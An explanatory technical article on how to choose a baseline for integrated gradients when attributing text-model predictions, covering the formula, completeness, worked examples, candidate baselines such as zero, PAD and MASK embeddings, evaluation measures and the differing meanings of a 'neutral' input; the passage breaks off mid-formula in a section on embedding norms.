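# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients on text

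## What is a baseline, and why does integrated gradients need one?

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input feature a number, positive or negative, for how much it contributed to that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for networks of any kind, and people have since used it widely on image and text classifiers. IG explains the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, called the baseline, which the user has to supply. The baseline represents missing information.

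The usual baseline for pictures is a black image, but text has no equally obvious blank input. People who apply IG to text have used vectors of zeros, special tokens from the model's vocabulary, averages, and randomly drawn text. These choices can lead to different explanations of the same prediction.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model computes with numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. For example, the tokenizer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many experiments on baselines use, keeps "support" whole but splits "empower" into "em" and "power". The model then looks up each index in a table to get a vector, called the token's embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, an embedding has 768 dimensions,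 so a sentence of ten tokens enters the network as 7,680 numbers.

IG works on embeddings because it needs inputs that can change by small amounts. There is no token between IDs 2,000 and 2,001, but a continuous line of vectors connects any two embeddings. Most points on that line don't correspond to any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) object to the standard method because the model wasn't trained on such inputs.

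Suppose the network is a sentiment classifier and its output F is the probability that a film review is positive. The gradient of F is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is how fast F changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, each feature adds its coefficient times its value to the output. The gradient is the closest thing a network has to a list of coefficients, so a natural first attempt at attribution multiplies each input number by its slope and adds up the products within each token. This score is called gradient times input.

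It fails when the output has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns x zero attribution, even though x is the only variable and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" rules out this result with a requirement called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ too, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

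Large networks saturate in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) tracks an image classifier's output as a picture fades in from the baseline. The output for the correct class rises sharply while the picture is still faint, then barely changes. Slopes measured at a confident prediction are therefore a poor basis for explaining it, though confident predictions are often the ones people want explained.

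### Why blame presupposes an absence

We concluded that x deserved credit in the ReLU example by comparing x = 2 with x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that anyone who blames a cause implicitly makes the same kind of comparison, between what happened and what would have happened without that cause. Someone who blames a closed bridge for a late arrival is comparing the journey with one in which the bridge was open. In a network, the baseline is the input that represents the absence of the cause.

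A network has no built-in way to represent a missing input. IG descends from the Aumann-Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. A participant in such a game is either in a coalition or out of it, and the game has a value in both cases. A network, however, requires a number in every input position, and any number may carry a meaning of its own. The Distill article gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is all zeros and a patient's blood sugar is 0, the two values are equal, so IG assigns blood sugar no importance, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

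### The formula and completeness

Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and i for one of the input numbers. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input changes from the baseline to the real input, passing through blends of the two. The integral averages the slope of F with respect to feature i along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

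That the numbers match is no accident. Along the path, F depends on α alone, and by the chain rule its rate of change is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope for feature i. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. One side becomes the total change in F, the other the sum of the attributions:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the entire change in output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives IG from the theorem that the line integral of a gradient equals the difference between the function's values at the endpoints, splitting the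 integral into one term per feature. A curved path would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable features when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a Riemann sum, an average over m evenly spaced points:

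IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

In the 2017 paper, 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though the experiments on a translation system used 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check the approximation, because the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′). If the gap, called the completeness error, is too large, the number of steps, m, should be increased. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) reports a completeness error of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250 for BERT on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

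On text, the formula gives one number for each dimension of each token's embedding, so a model with 768-dimensional embeddings produces 768 numbers per token, too many to read easily. The usual approach is to add them up to get one score per token. This score is the dot product of the averaged gradient at the token's position and the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline embedding. Adding keeps the sign, and it keeps completeness because the token scores have the same total as the original numbers.

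F can be either the probability of a class or its logit, the raw score from which the network's last step computes the probability. The choice hardly matters for a plain gradient, because going from logit to probability multiplies every slope by the same factor, so the ranking of the words doesn't change. Along IG's path the factor varies from point to point, so the ranking can change. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tried several gradient methods with both and saw a large difference only for IG.

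### One function, four baselines

The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ is enough to show what the baseline does. At the input (2, 3), its output is 6. Its slope is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂.

With the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path, and x₁ increases by 2, so its attribution is 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ increases by 3, so its attribution is also 3, half of the total of 6.

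If the baseline is instead (1, 0), where F is also 0, the path runs through (1 + α, 3α). The average slope for x₁ is still 1.5, but x₁ now goes only from 1 to 2, so its attribution drops to 1.5. The slope for x₂ is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and x₂ covers a distance of 3, so its attribution is 4.5. With the baseline (1, 1), the path runs through (1 + α, 1 + 2α). Multiplying average slope by distance gives attributions of 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1.5 × 2 = 3 for x₂. These add up to 5 rather than 6 because F is already 1 at this baseline. The table adds a fourth baseline, (0, 1).

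| Baseline | F at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Depending on the baseline, x₁ and x₂ get equal credit, x₂ gets three times the credit of x₁, or x₁ gets twice the credit of x₂. The function and the input are the same in every row, and every row satisfies completeness exactly. Completeness follows from calculus for any x′, so it can't be used to choose a baseline. Requiring an output near zero at the baseline, as the original paper advises, doesn't settle the choice either, because three of the four rows meet that condition but differ in which variable matters more.

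The attributions differ because F multiplies its variables. Neither variable produces the 6 alone, so the credit each receives depends on the other's value along the path. From (1, 0), x₁ starts with half of its final value and gets no credit for that half, while x₁ is at least 1 throughout x₂'s increase. If F were the sum x₁ + x₂, each variable's attribution would equal its change from the baseline. Words often interact in ways closer to the product, as when "not" precedes "good".

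The same function shows that the completeness error can reveal too few steps but not a poor choice of baseline. With the baseline (0, 0) and 20 steps, the Riemann sum gives 3.15 for each variable, or 6.3 in total, which is 5 per cent too much. With a single step, it gives 6 for each variable, which is the same as gradient times input, and the total of 12 is double the output. Adding steps shrinks the error towards zero equally well whether the baseline is sensible or absurd.

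Completeness also tends to be lost before anyone sees the scores. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, sums the scores across each token's dimensions and then divides all the token scores by the length of the vector they form. For the second row of the table, this turns 1.5 and 4.5 into about 0.32 and 0.95. The ranking stays the same, but the scores no longer add up to the output difference of 6, so a reader of the coloured words can't tell how large the total change in output was.

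### The candidates for text

Several of the baselines in use are special tokens, vocabulary entries that don't stand for any word. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the reference page of a popular software library for language models, defines them by their usual functions. The padding token (PAD) makes sequences the same length so that a model can process them in one batch. Attention, the mechanism by which positions in a sequence exchange information, normally ignores padding. The mask token (MASK) replaces hidden words in the training of models like BERT, which learn by predicting those words. The unknown token (UNK) replaces anything outside the vocabulary. BERT also has a start marker (CLS), which represents the whole sequence for classification, and a separator (SEP) between two sentences.

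Bastings and colleagues name zero vectors, the average embedding, UNK and MASK as possible baselines for language, and also test PAD. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, undated course notes on attribution for language models, adds random text to the list.

| Baseline | What fills each word's position | The notion of absence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | A vector of zeros | No signal |
| Padding token (PAD) | The embedding of PAD | An empty slot |
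| Mask token (MASK) | The embedding of MASK | A word is there, but hidden |
| Unknown token (UNK) | The embedding of UNK | A word the vocabulary lacks |
| Mean embedding baseline | The average of the vocabulary's embeddings | An average word |
| Sampled text | Embeddings of other text, often with an average over many draws (expected gradients) | Some other text |

Enguehard points out that GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next token, has no mask token, and he uses PAD for such models. A baseline can also leave some tokens unchanged. Captum's tutorial explains a BERT model that answers questions about a passage, and its baseline replaces every token of the question and the passage with PAD but keeps the start marker and the separators. These markers have the same embeddings in the input and the baseline, so their attribution is exactly zero.

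### How to score an explanation

Since the mathematics accepts every baseline, the case for one or another has to come from experiments, and experiments need a way to grade attributions without knowing the right answer. Most remove words and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define the two most common measures. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let r be the words that the attribution ranks highest:

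comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with probability 0.95. Without the top-ranked words, the probability falls to 0.40, and with only those words, it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it shows that the removed words evidently mattered. The name "sufficiency" is slightly misleading, since a low score is better and means the top-ranked words alone give nearly the original probability. Either measure can be negative if removing words makes the model more confident.

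Researchers must also choose how many words to cut. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of tokens to the top 50 per cent, while Sanyal and Ren, and later Enguehard, use only the top 20 per cent. Scores from the two schemes are not comparable. ERASER also reports the score of a random ranking for comparison. On its film reviews, random rankings reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and plain gradients reached 0.142.

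The third measure is called log-odds, although it uses a ratio of probabilities rather than odds. Sanyal and Ren replace the top-ranked words with zero padding, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and average the result over all sentences. If the probability again falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the score is about −0.87, and lower is better. The logarithm gives extra weight to sentences whose probabilities fall almost to zero.

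Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted tests of this kind from the start. Cutting a fifth of the words from a sentence makes it an odd input, so the probability may drop more because of the oddness than because the missing words were important. They could find no empirical test that separated the effects of damaged data, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Scores on these tests also change little when the attributions are computed more accurately. When Enguehard went from 50 to 250 steps, the completeness error fell more than fivefold, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

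Bastings and colleagues avoid cutting words. They plant made-up tokens in a dataset and let those tokens determine the label by a fixed rule, so they know which tokens a model should rely on. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive", while in a harder version both tokens appear and their order determines the label. The examples with planted tokens enlarge the dataset by 20 per cent, and a model trained on the mixture learns the rule. On test sentences that all contained planted tokens, their BERT models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted tokens.

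An attribution method should rank the planted tokens highest. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k highest-ranked tokens, averaged over the test sentences, with k equal to 1 or 2 depending on the rule. If a method ranks only one token of a pair in the top two, it scores 0.5, however low the other token ranks. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. This test is more reliable than removing tokens because the experimenters know what the model used. However, it is also narrower, since a baseline that works well for planted tokens may do worse on a review whose sentiment is spread over a dozen ordinary words.

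## What would count as a neutral input for text?

Sundararajan and colleagues write that most networks have a natural baseline, an input at which the prediction is neutral. Later authors use "neutral" for at least six different conditions. Three are about the model's output at the baseline, which must be near zero, as uncertain as possible, or equal to the model's average prediction. The other three are about the baseline itself, which must carry no signal, have stood for missing information during the model's training, or have a vector equally far from all words.

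A condition that specifies the model's output at the baseline determines the total that IG divides among the words, but not each word's share, as the product function x₁ × x₂ showed. A condition on the input can determine the shares by picking out a single vector, but the model's output at that vector could be anything.

### Near zero and free of signal

The original paper gives one condition of each kind. The first is that the baseline's score, F(x′), should be near zero. The attributions then sum to approximately F(x), so a reader can treat them as shares of the output and ignore the baseline.

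Requiring a near-zero score at the baseline works well for the paper's main example, an image classifier with a thousand classes. A uniform prediction gives each class a probability of 0.001, which is already near zero. With two classes, a near-zero score is a strong prediction for the other class. If a sentiment classifier gives the baseline a positive probability near 0, its negative probability is near 1, so an explanation of the negative class from the same baseline starts with a high score. The condition changes meaning again on the logit scale, because a logit of 0 in a two-class model corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

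The second condition is that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues added it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong answer. A tiny change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". The picture then meets the first condition, but it still shows a microscope, so attributions computed from it can contain artifacts of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues want the attributions to reflect only properties of the input.

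Ordinary text can carry a lot of signal even when the model's output is near zero. For example, a sentiment classifier would give "a tedious, joyless mess" a near-zero probability of being positive. If that review were the baseline for "a warm, funny delight", "warm" would get credit for replacing "tedious", and a reader who saw only the second review could not know that.

An input without signal can also fail the first condition. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, consider DETR, a model that finds objects in pictures and returns a box and a class score for each. Given a completely black image, DETR still returns boxes and scores. Cui and Fan conclude that one has to choose the blank input first and accept whatever the model returns for it as the output baseline. They consider it almost impossible to start from a desired output and work back to an input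 in a deep network.

### Maximum uncertainty

Several authors take that opposite route anyway. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe the baseline as an input that should produce a high-entropy prediction. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c

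One view is that an input is neutral when the model's prediction has maximum entropy. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With such a baseline, IG follows the prediction from uncertainty to certainty and attributes the change to the words. The same idea is used in document search. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) gives the example of a neutral baseline for which "relevant" and "not relevant" are equally probable.

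Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, turned the requirement into a procedure. Tan asks for whom a baseline is supposed to be uninformative. A black image looks empty to people, but to a classifier that sorts black images from white ones it is highly informative. An average of the training data is uninformative relative to the data. Tan wanted a baseline that is uninformative for the model, and defined it as the input with the highest output entropy:

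x′ = argmaxₓ H(softmax(f(x)))

Here f(x) is the list of logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Gradient ascent finds such an input. The input depends only on the model, so one search is enough for all predictions.

Tan tested the idea on tables and pictures, not on text. The first test used artificial tables in which a few features determined the label and the rest were irrelevant, so the right explanation was known. Small networks learned these tables with 100 per cent accuracy. Tan then ran IG from every baseline with the same value in all positions and measured how far the attributions were from the right answer. The error was lowest near the value where the network's entropy was highest. The main plots used an all-zero input, for which a zero baseline gives every feature an attribution of zero, but the other inputs led to the same result.

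Nobody knows the right explanation for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, including IG, in its place. The baseline that agreed best with the vote was again near the entropy maximum. In two networks whose maximum was away from zero, the best baseline shifted toward the maximum but didn't reach it. This suggests that zero baselines often work on images because the entropy of many networks happens to peak near zero.

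The last test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with their maximum-entropy values and used the entropy to measure how much information the prediction lost. Higher scores are better.

| Baseline for IG | MNIST, fully connected network | MNIST, convolutional network | CIFAR10 photographs, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking, without IG | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
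| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value everywhere | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any values | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

Tan's baseline clearly outperforms the others only on the simplest network. On ResNet18, the largest of the three, Gaussian noise did slightly better, and a random ranking came close to the zero baseline, so the test hardly separates good rankings from bad ones there. The test also favours Tan's baseline because it removes pixels by setting them to that baseline's values and scores the results by entropy. The artificial tables are better evidence, since their correct answers don't depend on entropy.

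High entropy has the same weakness as a near-zero score. A classifier may give "superb acting, dreadful plot" a probability of 0.5, where entropy is highest, because strong evidence on each side cancels out. Nearly every word in that input still carries signal. A second problem is that even a single-layer network with more than one continuous feature has infinitely many inputs with the same neutral output, as *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) points out. To choose among them, the paper sets every feature to a matching percentile of its own distribution, for example the 40th for features that raise the output and the 60th for features that lower it, and shifts the percentiles until the output is neutral. This makes sense for features such as income and debt, but the individual dimensions of a word embedding have no such meaning, and a vector assembled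 from their percentiles would probably not resemble any word.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, don't use a fixed baseline. Their method starts at the original picture and changes it in small steps so that the prediction moves towards equal probability for all classes. The resulting picture is the baseline, so each picture gets its own. Because adversarial examples show that invisible changes can alter a prediction, the method penalises changes that are not smooth across neighbouring pixels. On six image classifiers, these smoothness terms improved most of the scores, which suggests that equal class probabilities alone are not enough to define a good baseline. Text would need a different restraint, since neighbouring words don't resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do. Martino and Tschiatschek say that uses beyond images need their own restraints and separate validation.

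### Is neutral 0.5 or 0.09?

Uncertainty and lack of information are easy to confuse when the classes are equally common, but they differ in Liu and Avci's task. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and 9.7 per cent of their training comments were toxic. If we take the rate as 9 per cent for simplicity, a classifier that knows nothing about a comment does best, on average, to predict 0.09. This prediction is fairly confident, since its entropy is 0.44 bits, less than half the maximum of 1 bit at 0.5.

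The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and about −2.3 for p = 0.09. If the classifier gives a comment a probability of 0.95, the comment's logit is about 2.9. The attributions of its words sum to about 2.9 if the baseline's probability is 0.5, and to about 5.3 if it is 0.09.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Probability at the baseline | Logit at the baseline | Total to share for a comment at 0.95 |
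|---|---|---|---|
| Score near zero | 0.001 | −6.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of toxic comments | 0.09 | −2.3 | 5.3 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| A moderator's threshold | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The last row follows Izzo and colleagues, who define the neutral value as the model output at which the user's decision changes. They set it to 0.5 in their experiments, but a moderator who removes only comments that score above 0.8 would want to know what pushed a comment past 0.8.

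For milder comments, the choice of baseline can change even the sign of the total attribution. Liu and Avci's first classifier gave the harmless sentence "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915, and IG attributed most of that score to "gay". They retrained the classifier with a penalty on attributions to identity terms, and the toxicity fell to 0.141, a logit of −1.8. The words now lower the toxicity by 1.8 logits if the baseline's toxicity is 0.5, but raise it by 0.5 logits if the baseline's is 0.09. Someone checking whether the classifier is still biased could read the first result as reassuring and the second as a warning.

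Averaging predictions is a natural way to get the 0.09, since the average probability from a well-calibrated classifier matches the share of toxic comments. The Distill article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* justifies averaging by proposing that someone who doesn't know a feature's value should assume the distribution it comes from, not a value of 0. If the baselines are samples from the training data, the attributions sum, on average, to F(x) minus the mean of F over the samples. Izzo and colleagues object that this prevents the user from choosing the reference value.

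The average prediction also depends on whether we average probabilities or logits. If nine comments have a probability of 0.01 and a tenth has 0.81, their average probability is 0.09, which has a logit of −2.3, but their average logit is −4.0. A mean embedding baseline need not produce either average, because a network's output at the average input can differ from its average output. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on IG inside networks, points out that the mean of a layer's activations (the numbers it passes to the next layer) often differs from what the layer computes at the mean of the previous layer. For inputs of −1 and 1, for example, a ReLU's outputs are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but its output at the average input is 0.

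### Neutral predictions of the next word

A generative language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, whose frequencies are far more uneven than those of toxic and harmless comments. A maximum-entropy output would give every token the same probability. The analogue of the 9 per cent would give each token a probability equal to its frequency in ordinary text.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "the" makes up 5 per cent of all text, and the model predicts "the" with a probability of 0.6. Let F be the natural logarithm of that probability. If the baseline produces a uniform output, the attributions to the preceding words sum to log(0.6 × 50,000), or 10.3. If it produces the word frequencies, they sum to only log(0.6 / 0.05), or 2.5. The difference of 7.8 arises because "the" is common in any context, so a uniform reference credits the preceding words with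 something they didn't contribute. If the model instead gives a probability of 0.6 to a word that occurs once in a million tokens, the total is still 10.3 from the uniform output but 13.3 from the word frequencies.

If F is the probability instead of its logarithm, most of this difference disappears. The total for "the" is then 0.60 measured from the uniform output and 0.55 measured from the frequencies. Both references also give "the" a fairly low score, so the near-zero condition is little help in choosing between them.

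A blank input won't necessarily make the model produce a uniform or frequency-based output. A model given no text would presumably predict words that open documents, which differ from the most frequent words overall. Someone who wants a uniform or frequency-based output must therefore search for an input that produces it, and that search may find an adversarial one.

### Missing to the model, or equally far from every word

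The remaining conditions concern the embedding itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) chooses its baseline based on how the model was trained. Training repeatedly replaced words with the mask token, so the MASK embedding already signals a missing word. Models that only predict the next token have no such signal. The paper argues that zero vectors and padding are unfamiliar states for these models, which training never connected with missing information.

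This is an answer to Tan's question of whom the baseline is uninformative for, and it avoids a search. But it does not guarantee a neutral output. A sentiment classifier learns its classes from later training on labelled reviews, and that training doesn't require a probability of 0.5, or any other value, for a row of masks. The row also still shows how long the text is. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that a classifier's output for such a row varied with the row's length.

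Sinha Roy and Kundu also come closest to the idea of a vector equally far from all words. They recommend MASK partly because its training makes it "equally unbiased for all the words in the vocabulary". They don't support this with measured distances, and taken literally as geometry, the condition is almost impossible to meet. A point c is equally far from the embeddings e₁ and e₂ if

2c · (e₂ − e₁) = |e₂|² − |e₁|²

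Each extra word adds another equation like this. BERT has about 30,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so c would have to satisfy about 30,000 equations with 768 unknowns, which is impossible in general. The mean embedding instead minimises the average squared distance to the words. For three words at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the mean is 2, and its distances from them are 2, 1 and 3.

Equal distances wouldn't make the output neutral anyway. For example, if "bad" is at −1, "good" is at 1, and a classifier's logit is 3e + 2 for a word at position e, then the logit at the midpoint is 2 and the probability of a positive review is 0.88. Distance doesn't account for a classifier responding much more to some directions than to others.

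### The blind spot of a fixed baseline

Even a baseline that met all six conditions would hide something, because any feature that equals its baseline value receives an attribution of exactly zero. This happens to a blood sugar level of 0 when the baseline is also zero. It also happens in the function x₁ × x₂ with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (2, 0). There, x₂ receives the whole output of 6 and x₁ receives nothing, although setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

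The Distill article demonstrates this with images. With a black baseline, IG doesn't highlight black pixels even when they make up the object, and the same happens with any other single colour. The article also explains that a feature at its baseline value counts as missing, and missing features shouldn't look important, so this behaviour isn't simply an error. The problem arises when the same value means "missing" in the baseline and something else in the input.

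Integrated gradients gives a token zero attribution when its whole embedding equals the baseline's, which on text happens mainly with special tokens. Liu and Avci's classifier kept only tokens that occurred at least five times in the data. In such a classifier, an insult with an unusual spelling may turn into UNK, and UNK may become a sign of toxicity. With UNK as the baseline, these tokens always get zero attribution. Liu and Avci's classifier also padded short comments to 100 tokens. If the padding influences the output, for example because short comments are less often toxic, attributions computed with a PAD baseline don't show that influence at all. Ordinary words whose embeddings are close to the baseline's in some dimensions also lose attribution in those dimensions, though this is harder to see.

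Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any token that is the same in the input and the baseline, and some users rely on this. Like Captum's tutorial, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves special tokens unchanged in the baseline so that their attributions stay at zero.

One way to avoid this problem is to use a baseline that differs from the input everywhere. For images, the Distill article tries the picture that is farthest from the input, pixel by pixel, and finds that it contains a great deal of information about the original, so it no longer represents missing information. In Tan's test on the fully connected network, this baseline scored 0.131, less than half the score of the zero baseline. A blurred copy of the picture looks more like missing information to a person, but it results in little attribution to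 areas where neighbouring pixels are similar. Random noise doesn't favour any colour, but a single draw can still match a few of the input's pixels by chance. Averaging over many draws reduces that risk but requires choosing a distribution.

### Does every baseline just ask a different question?

One response is to give up on finding a neutral baseline. An attribution always explains a difference, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that every method whose scores add up to a prediction needs a reference point, whether or not its users mention one. On this view, a baseline can't be neutral or biased, because choosing one means choosing which contrastive question of the form "why this output and not that one?" to ask.

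*Shapley in Context* (2026) explains a language model's assessment of the risks in companies' reports. It uses Shapley values, which are related to IG but switch features between present and absent instead of blending them. With an empty text as the baseline, the attributions show what each part of a report contributes to the assessment. With the same company's report from an earlier year as the baseline, they show what the changes contribute. A warning that appears in both reports matters in the first comparison but drops out of the second. That blind spot is what the analyst wants here, because a passage that hasn't changed can't explain a change. Martino and Tschiatschek allow similar choices at the output, where the reference can be a tie between two classes. The attributions then explain why the model scored one class above the other.

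This removes much of the conflict between the six conditions. The moderator with a threshold of 0.8 and the researcher who starts from the 9 per cent are asking different questions, and neither number is wrong. It also means that anyone who publishes an explanation has to state the baseline, because "the word 'gay' raised the toxicity" is incomplete without it.

Even if every baseline corresponds to a contrastive question, not all baselines are equally good. The altered microscope picture corresponds to a question that hardly anyone would want answered. A baseline can also be wrong for the question the user has in mind. Someone who picks zero vectors to find out what happens when the words are missing will get the answer to a different question if the model treats zeros as a strange kind of word.

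Experiments with known answers support this reply, though not yet for text. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) built a decision tree for handwritten digits whose structure reveals the true Shapley value of every input. The method's learned baseline values came closer to the truth than the usual alternatives did. However, a Shapley value depends on what counts as absent, so calculating the true values already required choosing an answer to the disputed question. This objection applies less to Tan's artificial tables, in which some columns had no bearing on the label. Whatever the input is compared with, an explanation of a network that has learned the rule should give those columns little or no credit, and some baselines came much closer to that than others.

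Experiments like these can show that a baseline is bad, but they don't provide a rule for choosing one. Apollo Research defends IG as a decent method but concedes that it has no principled way to pick the baseline.

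## Is the all-zero embedding a sound baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero baseline for text. They concede that a vector of zeros isn't a valid input to a text network, unlike a black image for an image network. But they argue that unimportant words tend to end up with embeddings of small norm (length) after training, so in the limit, unimportance corresponds to the zero vector.

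"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the zero baseline on two text models. The first is a convolutional network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. IG highlighted "how many" and "total number" as signs of a question that needs a number, and showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The second is a translation system, for which the baseline sets every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. IG traced the German "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". These results make sense, but the paper tries no other baseline on either model, so this shows only that zero can work.

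Zero is a reasonable baseline for a layer that multiplies its input by weights and adds up the products, because a vector of zeros adds nothing to that sum. It is also available in every model, including those without a mask token, and it differs from the embedding of almost every word, so it doesn't hide words' contributions the way an UNK baseline hides those of unknown words. *LIG* (2026) applies IG within the layers of a language model, mainly using a token's own vector as the baseline. That choice makes the token's contribution to itself zero by construction, so *LIG* estimates that contribution from a zero baseline instead. A 2025 comparison ranked zero above the alternatives.

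However, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues raised an early doubt in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). They applied IG to a BERT model that answers questions about a passage and saw no pattern in the attributions. They speculated that the main reason was the zero baseline, which they thought unsuitable for word embeddings, but they didn't test this by rerunning IG with another baseline. They called the choice of a better one an open issue. Their own method replaces words with a learned vector rather than zeros, because using zeros would assume that the zero vector carries no information.

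### Do unimportant words have short vectors?

The 2017 paper doesn't report any norms, but Schakel and Wilson (2015) measured the lengths of word vectors in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*. They used word2vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, and trained it on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Function words did get short vectors. "The" has a length of 1.49 and "of" 1.51, while "black", which mostly occurs in "black holes", has 3.24. Schakel and Wilson explain that when a word is used in many different contexts, training pulls its vector in many directions, and the pulls partly cancel out. "May", usually a verb in these abstracts, has a length of 2.23, while "June" has 5.95, although "June" occurs only 73 times and "may" 2,229 times.

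But the short vectors don't seem to approach zero. The average of all the vectors has a length of 1.37, and the vectors for the most frequent words and punctuation marks are close to that length. Vectors trained on Wikipedia, which covers many topics, had no common direction, so their average is presumably nearer to zero. Length also rises with frequency up to about 30 occurrences before it starts to fall, so a short vector can mean that the word was rare in the training data.

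*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) separated frequency from meaning by splitting a word's occurrences among made-up words, which then had the same contexts but different frequencies. Their vectors still differed in length, roughly in line with frequency. The experiments also included a meaningless word, VOID, whose vector was not zero and had a direction of its own.

The best support for the small-norm argument comes from Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*. They measure how informative a word w is by how much the words near it differ from words in general. This quantity, KL(w), is 0.04 for "the" and about 11 for the most specialised words. In word2vec embeddings, the squared norm rises almost linearly with it, with an R² of 0.83 for words that occur more than 1,000 times. Their theory explains why:

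2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀ G (u_w − ū)

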